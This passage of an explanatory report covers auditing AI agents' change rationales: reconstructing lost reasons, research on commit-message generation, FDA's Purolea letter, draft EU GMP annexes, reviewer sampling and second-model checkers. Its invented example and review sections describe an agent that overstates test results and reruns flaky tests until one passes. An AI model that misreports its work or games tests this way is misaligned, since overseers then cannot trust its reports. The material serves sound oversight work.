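If the original session is still open and its context is intact, the model has the engineer's instruction, its tool results and the text it wrote while working. It can look up the test count and report 12 of 240 instead of guessing, much as an operator who forgot to write down a temperature can check the chart. Its explanation of why it made the change is less reliable, since the experiments on self-explanation found that models can misreport what drove their behaviour, but it can quote anything it wrote before the edit.

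The company should save the full log before questioning the AI, because the questions lengthen the session and may trigger compaction. The questions should also be neutral, unlike "Did you lower the threshold to catch near-duplicates?", which suggests an answer.

In the example, the session closed five weeks ago. Someone could open a new session with the same model, but using a model doesn't normally change its weights (the numbers set in training), so the September session didn't alter them. Unless the software supplies saved notes, the new session has no record of the work. The model may still write "I lowered the threshold because…", and the "I" makes a guess look like a first-hand account. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* criticises people who take such explanations seriously. As a test, its author asked ChatGPT to revisit a made-up conversation in which it had urged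 a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. As the title suggests, a chatbot can produce an account of its past conduct without having any record of it.

A new session does share the old one's tendencies, so rerunning the task is more useful than asking the model what it remembers.

A different model that gets only the diff has the least evidence. The diff would look the same whether the agent wanted to catch near-duplicates, shorten the run or copy a setting from another project, or had misread the scale. The model therefore has to fall back on the most common reason for changes of this kind.

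Suppose 70% of such changes are meant to improve duplicate removal. A model that always gives the most likely reason would be right 70% of the time. If the company filled 100 gaps this way, all 100 records would give duplicate removal as the reason, and the 30 changes made for other reasons, including any shortcuts, would be impossible to find.

The new session and the different model both produce a guess, so the evidence the company supplies matters more than which one it uses.

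### How well models recover what changed and why

Many developers would like software to write their commit messages, so researchers have studied generating them from the diff alone at length. In *CAMGen* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three evaluators rated messages for 50 commits on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing how each message was produced. The same model wrote one set from the diff alone and another from the diff plus related code and similar past commits.

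| What the evaluators rated | Diff only | With added context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of what changed | 2.65 | 3.34 | 0.69 |
| Explanation of why | 2.30 | 3.05 | 0.75 |
| Grammar, fluency and clarity | 3.68 | 3.73 | 0.05 |

The extra evidence improved the explanations considerably but barely changed the fluency, so a reader who judged the messages by their polish would have found the poorly informed ones almost as good. Even the higher "why" score doesn't show that the stated reasons were the real ones. The evaluators could compare each message with the developer's own, but they rated whether the reason was coherent and consistent with the change, and a wrong reason can be both.

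In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the commit messages and diffs for 30 design decisions and compared the models' accounts with the reasons developers had documented. They then reviewed the output of the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, by hand. It usually described the changes well but often left out the reason. In one case it listed the classes involved in moving a calculation, but not the locking problem that had prompted the move. Showing it examples of documented decisions made its answers shorter and better styled, but didn't recover the missing reasons.

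This study was small and had only one reviewer, but its explanation is convincing. The reason for a change is usually in an issue discussion or a design document, so Karan and colleagues expect the problem to persist as models improve. A more capable model would probably give the right reason more often, but its errors would also be harder to spot. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes a way to avoid the problem by automatically recording a model's assumptions while it generates the code.

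Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation*, also hold that the diff alone can't fully reveal the intent. Their system matches commits to the problem reports they resolved. It infers a reason from the diff, then revises that reason in light of each report it compares with the commit, so one commit can end up with different reasons for different reports. This is harmless in their system because the revised reasons are used only to rank candidates. It would be alarming in an audit, because the reason for a change would depend on which problem the auditor had in mind.

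A plausible reason can differ from the actual one. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4, generate arguments for 100 decisions. Only about 27% of the arguments matched those that human experts had given, though newer models might match more often. The researchers judged most of the others helpful, and at most 3.2% potentially misleading. A reader who checked these arguments for mistakes would therefore have found few, even though most were not the experts' reasons.

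Models also misdescribe the change itself. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) reports hallucinations in 14.2% to 21.6% of commit messages written by three small models. Most were statements that conflicted with the code. One message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol when the code applied to versions below 3. Current large models probably do better, and a reviewer can catch such errors by reading the diff.

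A wrong reason is harder to catch, because a model writes a guess in the same style as a report of something in its context. "Lowered the threshold to shorten the run" could be based on a log and "lowered the threshold to catch near-duplicates" on nothing but the diff, yet the sentences look alike. A person who can't remember may hesitate or write "I think". A model can state its confidence if asked, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* treats low stated confidence as a good sign that an answer can't be trusted. But models may misjudge their confidence, so a high figure doesn't rule out a guess.

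Readers may even prefer a guessed rationale to the developer's own. In *Contextual Code Retrieval for Commit Message Generation* (2025), two of the researchers scored developers' messages significantly lower than models' messages, although the developers knew why they had made the changes.

### Looking for a reason before generating one

The reason may be written down elsewhere. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read the documents connected with 63 commits from five Java projects. The commit message stated the goal of the change in 60 cases, but the need for it in only 10. Other documents, mostly issue reports and pull requests, stated the need in another 24. The researchers didn't find the need for the remaining 29 in any of the documents they read.

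One of the 63 came from OkHttp, a library that apps use to fetch data from the web. The commit message recorded that the developers were dropping support for ALPN, a feature that lets an app and a server agree on a protocol. The reason was in two issue reports, which described an Android fault that could crash the app when it used ALPN.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool called Argus, which picks out sentences that express a goal, a need or a rejected alternative and summarises them. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant, so a person would have to discard about half of them. The design is still worth copying because a reader can trace the summary back to sentences in existing documents.

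In the invented example, a search finds a ticket the engineer filed on 1 September asking for a shorter training run. The ticket is evidence of what she wanted, and it makes one explanation of the change more likely than the diff alone would.

### Writing the late entry

The GMP late entry, with its open label, real date and stated reason for lateness, needs only a few additions to work for a reconstructed rationale:

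1. Save copies of the surviving evidence, and list what is missing and how it was lost.
2. Ask the people involved, and record what they remember under their own names with today's date.
3. If a model drafts the text, give it all the evidence and ask for every reason that fits, with the support for each. Keep the prompt and the model's version.
4. Label the text as reconstructed, with the date of writing and the real author.
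5. Separate what the evidence shows from what the author infers.
6. Leave the original gap visible, and attach the new text beside it.
7. Decide whether to keep the change on evidence gathered now.

Asking for every reason that fits the change shows that the rationale is uncertain, while asking for "the rationale" encourages a single confident answer. A list of reasons takes longer to read, but the reviewer learns what further evidence would show which reason is correct.

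With the label, later readers, including models, can see that the rationale is a guess. Zhou, Chen and colleagues note that agents increasingly use commit messages to pass information to one another. If the company files a guess without a label, an agent that searches the project next year may cite it as the documented reason. A tool like Argus could also extract the guess, which would then seem to have a source.

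Leaving the gap visible means keeping the old commit message as it is. Git can attach a note to an existing commit without changing it, but doesn't share notes with other copies of the project unless configured to. A company could also keep the late entry in its ticket system and link to it. Both options are less convenient than correcting the message, but they keep it clear that nobody recorded a reason in September.

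Here are two entries that the company in the invented example might write on 6 October.

| Part of the entry | Misleading version | Correct late entry |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Change rationale | Reconstructed rationale (late entry) |
| Date | 1 September 2026 | Written 6 October 2026, 35 days after the change |
| Author | The engineer | Drafted by a language model (version and prompt attached) in a new session with no record of the work; checked and signed by the reviewer |
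| Why it is late | Blank | The squashed commit's message gave no reason, and the company deleted the log on 1 October |
| Evidence used | Blank | Squashed commit of 1 September, 17:30; the engineer's ticket of the same day; her recollection on 6 October that she did not specify a threshold |
| What the evidence shows | Lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80. All tests pass. | The threshold went from 0.90 to 0.80. The ticket asked for a shorter training run. |
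| Reason | 0.90 was missing near-duplicates | Not recorded. Inferred: probably to shorten the run, as the ticket asked. Catching near-duplicates is also possible. |
| Still unknown | Blank | Which tests ran, and whether the agent considered other thresholds |
| Decision | Blank | Restored 0.90 today for new runs. Will return to 0.80 only if all 240 tests pass and at least 180 of 200 sampled deletions are true duplicates. |

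The misleading version has a false date and author, and it reports a test result for which no evidence survives. It is shorter and reads better, and its reason might be true, but an engineer who trusted it might lower the threshold on another filter, believing that somebody had found near-duplicates at 0.90.

### Justifying the change afresh or reverting it

Even the correct entry can't justify the change, because its reason is only an inference. It is also too late to make a contemporaneous record of September's decision. But the company has to decide in October whether to keep using 0.80, and it can record that decision properly. It can treat 0.80 as a new proposal, test it, and have someone approve or reject it before the next training run.

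The reviewer does the testing that should have been done the first time. She runs all 240 tests on the current version, then checks a random sample of 200 of the extra deletions to see how many were duplicates. If 190 were, the true share of duplicates among the extra deletions is probably between 91% and 97%. She should set the pass mark before drawing the sample, because people have an incentive to accept a change that is already live.

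Justifying a change afresh makes sense when the change seems useful and takes little work to test, or when later work depends on it. The company keeps the benefit of the change and gets better evidence for it than the original commit message would have provided.

Reverting is usually quicker, and nobody has to work out why the agent made the change. It is the better choice if nobody can name a benefit, if testing would take more effort than the change is worth, or if the change affects security and the company can't wait for the tests. It also gives people a reason to record rationales, since unexplained changes will be reverted.

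But a revert is also a change, and it can do damage. Reverting the OkHttp commit because its message gave no reason would have brought back the crashes. Later code may also rely on the new behaviour, so the company should run the tests after a revert too.

In the example, the company can restore 0.90 for new runs while the reviewer tests 0.80. The worst likely result is a longer training run. Restoring 0.90 doesn't help any model that the company trained on the filtered data in September, because that data lacked the missing documents. The company has to evaluate any such model separately and perhaps retrain it.

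### If the reconstruction is good enough for maintainers

A maintainer might find all this fussy because she wants to know how the filter works, and she can learn that from a good reconstruction whether or not it matches what happened in September. It would be more useful to her than "Update filter config". The 12 Java programmers who tried Argus found its summaries helpful for understanding unfamiliar changes. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), a model inferred the requirements of two projects from their code. Human evaluators rejected only 7 (6.1%) of the 114 requirements that it marked as implemented.

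Models do worse on some other questions about code. *RubberDuckBench* (2026) found hallucinations in models' answers to 58.3% of its questions on average, although the models it tested, such as o3, are now old. The maintainer can check for such errors by comparing the explanation with the code or running a test.

A rationale reconstructed later may describe a change accurately but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model trained on filtered data turns out to be bad at writing contracts, and an investigator suspects that the agent's duplicate filter deleted contracts that were merely similar. He needs to know whether the agent cut data to save time, because it may have done the same elsewhere. If the reconstruction gives duplicate removal as the reason, he could end his inquiry too early.

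Maintainers sometimes need the history too. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls the absence or erosion of explicit rationale, goals and constraints "intent debt". A maintainer who wants to permanently restore the threshold to 0.90 needs to know whether anyone relies on the shorter run, which she can't learn from the code. A plausible AI-generated explanation may not give her a lasting understanding of the system either, a concern raised in one practitioner's account in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026).

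The maintainer wants an explanation of the filter, and the company can put it in the project's documentation as a description of the current code, with the current date. That description is not a record of September, and she can correct it whenever the code changes. The late entry stays with the commit, with its reason left as "not recorded" unless someone finds better evidence.

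## Human review and clearance of AI-written records

Somebody has to accept or reject each rationale, whether an agent wrote it on time or a colleague reconstructed it later. In a drug firm, the quality unit makes that decision for procedures and records. In April 2026, FDA cited a firm that had put AI-written documents into use without reviewing them.

### The Purolea letter

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter dated 2 April to a homeopathic drug maker in Livonia, Michigan. Much of it concerns ordinary failings, such as the insects, filth and leaves an investigator saw in the plant during a three-day inspection in October 2025. The firm had also released products without testing them for microbes, and its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

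A separate passage covers what FDA calls inappropriate use of AI. The owner had told investigators that she used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA's rules. The agents created the firm's drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. A master record is the template for every batch record, so an error in it affects multiple batches.

FDA wrote that a firm that uses AI to draft documents must check that they are accurate and comply with CGMP. It did not object to the AI drafting itself, but it cited the failure to check the documents as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications.

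The investigators also found that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, which means collecting evidence that a process consistently delivers a good product. The owner replied that she hadn't known about this requirement because the AI agent never told her. Hubmayr's blog post for an industry association, *What You're Not Told by AI*, presents her reply as a direct quotation, "The AI never told us it was required." FDA's letter contains only a paraphrase, so it doesn't support citing that sentence as her words.

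Reading the agent's documents more carefully might not have exposed the missing validation. A set of procedures can be accurate in every line and still leave out something the law requires, so the reviewer needs a list of requirements compiled independently of the agent.

The firm had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, FDA requires an authorised person in the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

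### How much review is enough

The FDA letter is about documents that nobody reviewed. FDA did not accuse the firm of false dates, and the letter doesn't mention explanations of changes. It therefore supports requiring a person to clear an agent's rationale, but it doesn't help decide what to do when a cleared rationale turns out to be wrong.

FDA addressed the letter to one firm, but Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, has since said more generally that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before anyone acts on it (quoted in National Law Review, *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing*, 2026).

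National Law Review discusses how much human review AI output needs. If a person has to study every output closely, AI saves little time. A standard that allowed lighter review of output from tools with proven reliability would encourage firms to improve the tools. Without one, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they may have to answer for a violation.

If a software company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each rationale, the reviews take about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. A drug firm that makes a few AI-assisted changes a week can easily meet FDA's demand. The software company isn't bound by it, and will probably review its riskiest changes in full and sample the rest.

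### Europe's undecided rule on generative models

*Annex 22*, the July 2025 draft on AI from European regulators and PIC/S, covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It advises firms not to use generative AI or large language models in critical GMP applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Firms could use these models for other GMP work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the outputs suit their purpose.

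The draft doesn't mention change rationales, and it is unclear whether writing them counts as a critical GMP use. A model that writes the justification for altering a sterilisation cycle arguably has a direct impact on data integrity, because its text goes into the record that the quality unit relies on. The firm could reply that the model only drafts and a person decides. Drapeau (2026) points out in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the draft never uses the word "agent", so a firm has to work out an agent's status from the properties the draft does define.

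The exclusion of generative models may not remain in the final annex. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft. In its notice for a workshop on the annex, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA says the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing these models. Experts presented their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group was due to review them in private the next day. EMA asked the experts how much human oversight a firm still needs once it has guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two is enough. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry and professional associations were to lead all six topics, so the results may mainly reflect their views.

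EMA expects the workshop to produce a report, but its event page has only the agenda. The exclusion is still a proposal. On 4 November 2026, *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, still treated the July 2025 text as the current draft. The trade news item *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* reports that the inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, list publication for early 2027.

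Two clauses on human review are useful either way. Under clause 3.3, a firm that has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should write down that person's responsibilities and monitor their training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, it should also keep records of the reviews, which may have to cover every output. Drapeau says a firm has to establish more about the person when it can establish less about the model. Bhandari finds assessing the person harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that somebody reviews consistently.

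### Checking the reason for a change

Draft Annex 11, on computerised systems, covers rationales in more detail. The 2011 version still applies, according to the software vendor Scilife. In that version, according to ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version*, regulators asked firms to consider audit trails based on risk, document reasons for changes and review the trails regularly. The draft would make audit trails mandatory for systems that control processes or manage data. An earlier edition of EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* set a target of finishing draft Chapter 4 in the first quarter of 2026, in parallel with Annex 11, so this work is running late.

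In the draft, PIC/S proposes that people not directly involved in the work review the audit trail, following a written procedure that sets out who reviews what and when. They should normally finish before the firm releases the batch. They need not read every entry, because PIC/S acknowledges that this may not be effective and prefers to target reviews by risk. However, it says "a key element should be to verify the reason why a change is made".

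Verifying the reason for a change is difficult when an agent made the change. The draft doesn't specify whether "verify" means checking the evidence for the stated reason or testing whether that reason produced the change. Testing would mean rerunning the task many times, which nobody will do for a routine edit, so the reviewer should record what she checked.

The draft's requirement that audit trails log all "manual user interactions" also fits agents badly. An agent's edit through a programming interface is not manual in any ordinary sense, so a firm that followed the wording literally could leave it out of the trail. And when the system requires a reason for a change, the agent will always supply one, so a reviewer won't see a blank field that would show something is missing.

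### What the reviewer needs to see

In its 2018 guidance, FDA says that whoever reviews a record should review its audit trail at the same time. If the regulations require review of the data after each significant manufacturing step, or before batch release, the reviewer checks the audit trail then too. Where the regulations set no frequency, the firm chooses one based on how critical the data are, what controls exist and how the product could be harmed.

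For an agent's change, the natural equivalent of batch release is the merge, or the start of the training run if that is when the change takes effect. A reviewer who gets only the rationale at that point is in the same position as a quality unit that receives a batch summary without the batch record. She needs:

- the diff for the version she is approving, including any edits made after the tests;
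- the log entries behind each claim, opened at the right place, so that she doesn't have to search a six-hour session;
- every earlier version of the rationale, with the times;
- the instructions the agent received, including the standing ones;
- the tests or checks that the agent could have run but didn't.

The person who gave the agent its task should not be the only reviewer. In the invented example, the engineer asked for a shorter run and got one, so she has a reason to be pleased with it. She can answer questions about what she wanted, but a colleague would do the review under the independence rule in draft Annex 11.

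The reviewer should also count how many times the agent ran each check. FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory tests sample after sample until one passes. An agent can do something similar by rerunning an unreliable test until it succeeds, then reporting only the success. If a test passes at random half the time, an agent that runs it up to five times has a 97% chance of getting a pass. "All tests pass" would be true of the last run, but only the log would show the earlier failures. Some reruns are legitimate because the agent fixed the code in between, so the reviewer has to check whether anything changed between runs.

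The order of reading probably matters too. A reviewer who reads the rationale first will tend to look in the diff for what it describes. If she instead starts with the diff and the log and writes her own one-line description, she can compare it with the agent's version. This takes a minute or two for a small change. In the invented example, she might write "threshold down from 0.90 to 0.80, 12 tests run", which would make both defects in the agent's message obvious.

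### An approval that says what was checked

Many code reviews end with a click on "approve" or a comment of "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). A later reader can't tell from either whether the reviewer opened the log, read only the description or trusted the author. Under draft Annex 11, the system would prompt signers for the meaning of their signature where applicable, such as reviewer or approver, and display it with their name and the time. This would be an improvement, but the label "reviewer" still wouldn't show what the person reviewed.

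Suppose that, in the invented example, a colleague reviews the change at 17:10, before the merge, and has already sent back the claim about the full test suite. Her approval of the corrected version could contain:

- **Checked:** the diff, and the log from 14:00 to 14:06. The threshold went from 0.90 to 0.80. The agent ran 12 of 240 tests once, and all 12 passed.
- **Not checked:** whether the extra deletions are duplicates, and whether the stated reason was the agent's real one.
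- **Approved for:** a trial on a copy of the data. The main training run must wait for all 240 tests and a sample of the deletions.
- **Signed:** her name, her role as reviewer, the date and time, and the hash of the version she read.

The second item protects the reviewer, who might otherwise have to answer for checks nobody asked her to make, and the next person can use it to see where to start. People will want to leave it out because it makes the approval look weak.

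Two more rules in the draft would stop an approval from applying to something the person hadn't seen. A user would have to log in again in full to sign, since PIC/S doesn't accept reliance on an earlier login. Without the engineer's password, an agent working in her open session could then edit files but not approve them. If anyone changed a signed record, the system would have to block the change or show the record as unsigned. Some code-hosting services can already cancel an approval when somebody adds a commit. A squash after approval should also count as a change to the record, unless software confirms that the approved diff and rationale are unchanged.

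### How well people catch errors

All this assumes that a careful person with the right documents will notice a misstatement. Regulators rely heavily on that assumption, but neither the Purolea letter nor draft Annex 22 gives a figure for how many errors a reviewer catches.

Hubmayr blames the Purolea case partly on automation bias, the tendency to scrutinise a machine's output less because it looks complete and authoritative. He argues that polished text lacks the usual surface signs of error. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements. A simpler explanation is that the owner seems to have lacked basic knowledge of the rules.

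Bhandari's column describes a European drug firm that built an AI tool to read reports of deviations (departures from procedure) and propose a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification. During a periodic review, someone sorted the classifications by site and found that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had learned from data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model scored deviations low when the reports lacked words such as "sterile", so it mislabeled some high-risk deviations.

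The quality team reviewed every output, which is about as much as any regulator could ask, and still missed the problem because each classification was plausible on its own. The same can happen with rationales. In the invented experiment that reran the filter task 40 times, any of the 19 messages that gave duplicate removal as the reason would have seemed reasonable. They look suspicious only when compared with the instructions, which show that the threshold rarely changed unless somebody had asked for a shorter run. A company should therefore sort its approved rationales by agent, instruction and stated reason every month or so.

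Some evidence from software suggests the same, though none of it measures detection directly. Maintainers merged more than a quarter of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged, and in another study two researchers rated commit messages written by models higher than the developers' own. If readers prefer the better-written account, they can miss that a fluent one gives the wrong reason.

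Drapeau proposes testing whether reviewers can spot an invented reference, an unsupported claim about a cause, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. He would apply each result only to that reviewer and to a specific system, version and use, and reassess it when any of these changes. That seems right, since a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next.

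A company can run such a test by planting misstatements in copies of old rationales and mixing them into a reviewer's practice queue. The planted versions have to stay out of the real project history, where they would be false records. If a reviewer finds 22 of 40 planted misstatements, or 55%, her true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 69% because the sample is so small. Her rate may also be lower in daily work, where she isn't expecting a test and real errors may be subtler than planted ones.

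### How many rationales to check

A company that can't review everything may want to show that misstatements are rare. Suppose it draws n rationales at random, a reviewer checks each against the log, and she finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all rationales contain a misstatement and she catches a share d of those she sees, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p × d)ⁿ

To support the claim "under 1%" at 95% confidence, the company needs a sample large enough that a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were 1%. With a perfect reviewer, that takes 299 rationales, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. With a reviewer who catches 55%, the condition becomes 0.9945ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and the sample rises to 544. The last column assumes 15 minutes per rationale.

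| Share of misstatements the reviewer catches | Clean rationales needed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 75 |
| 87% | 343 | 86 |
| 55% | 544 | 136 |
| 40% | 748 | 187 |

If a company checks 299 records, finds no errors, and assumes its reviewer catches every error when she actually catches 55%, it has shown only that the error rate is below about 1.8%. Since nobody knows the detection rate d exactly, it would be safer to plan with the low end of the range estimated from her test. She found 22 of 40 errors, which puts the low end at 40% and raises the sample to 748 records.

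The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company draws the sample at random from all the rationales it wants to make a claim about. The first 299 of the month won't do, and neither will 299 that an agent picked.
- The sample is a small part of the total. If the company has only 500 rationales, it needs fewer than 299.
- "Misstatement" has a fixed meaning, settled before anyone looks.
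- The reviewer catches every kind of misstatement equally often. In practice she will probably catch a wrong test count more often than a wrong reason, so the two deserve separate estimates.
- The agents, models and instructions stay the same. A new model version needs a new sample.

The company also has to set the sample size beforehand. If the reviewer finds a misstatement among the 299 rationales, the company can't discard that case or keep drawing until 299 in a row have none, which would be testing into compliance again. It could plan from the start to allow one misstatement, but a perfect reviewer would then need 473 rationales.

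Even an error rate under 1% allows for almost 2,500 misstatements a year at 250,000 sessions with one rationale each, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are. Sampling also won't reliably find something very rare and very harmful, such as a backdoor hidden behind a routine message. Changes to security, training data or the logging itself therefore need their own review every time, whatever the sample shows. For a drug firm, sampling doesn't replace clearance, because FDA told Purolea that a person must clear any output.

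### A second model as checker

PIC/S encourages firms to use tools for audit-trail review. An obvious one is a second model, which can compare every rationale with the log without fatigue. FaithDetector, a checker built by Yang and colleagues, caught about 87% of false or unsupported claims in their tests.

The checker's alarms would be less reliable in a company where misstatements are rare. About a fifth of the claims in those tests were bad, and the checker wrongly flagged roughly 2.2% of the good ones. If only 10 in every 1,000 claims were bad, it would raise about 9 correct alarms and 22 false ones at the same rates. The alarms would still be useful, because a reviewer could examine those 31 claims closely but could only skim all 1,000.

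How much a model adds to human review depends on whether the model and the reviewer miss the same errors. If a person who catches 55% of errors and a model that catches 87% both check every rationale, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.45 × 0.13, or about 6%, of the errors. Together they catch about 94%. If the person misses everything the model misses, together they catch 87%, the same as the model alone. They catch fewer if the person reads only the rationales the model flags and dismisses some of the correct flags. If the person dismisses one in five correct flags, they catch about 70%.

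Two models are likely to share more errors than a model and a person. Models from the same developer learned from much the same data, so a checker may well accept the agent's faulty arguments. If a rationale wrongly states that a lower similarity threshold deletes fewer documents, a checker that makes the same mistake could approve it. A second copy of Bhandari's classifier, trained on data from the same sterile factory, would probably have confirmed the first copy's low scores for the packaging site. Even a very different model can't find an error if it and the agent work from the same incomplete log.

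Shared errors can also make a checker look more accurate than it is. If FaithDetector and the labels used to score it are wrong about the same claim, the test counts the detector as right, so its published accuracy could be too high.

A company can reduce the overlap in what the human reviewer and the AI checker miss by using a checker from another developer and having it describe the change from the diff and log before it sees the rationale. Simple programs should still check the test counts, because the rationale's wording doesn't affect their results. The company can then give the person and the model the same planted misstatements and see which ones both miss. If both keep missing wrong reasons while catching wrong test counts, a third checker of the same kind won't help much, and the reviewer would do better to sample what the change actually did.
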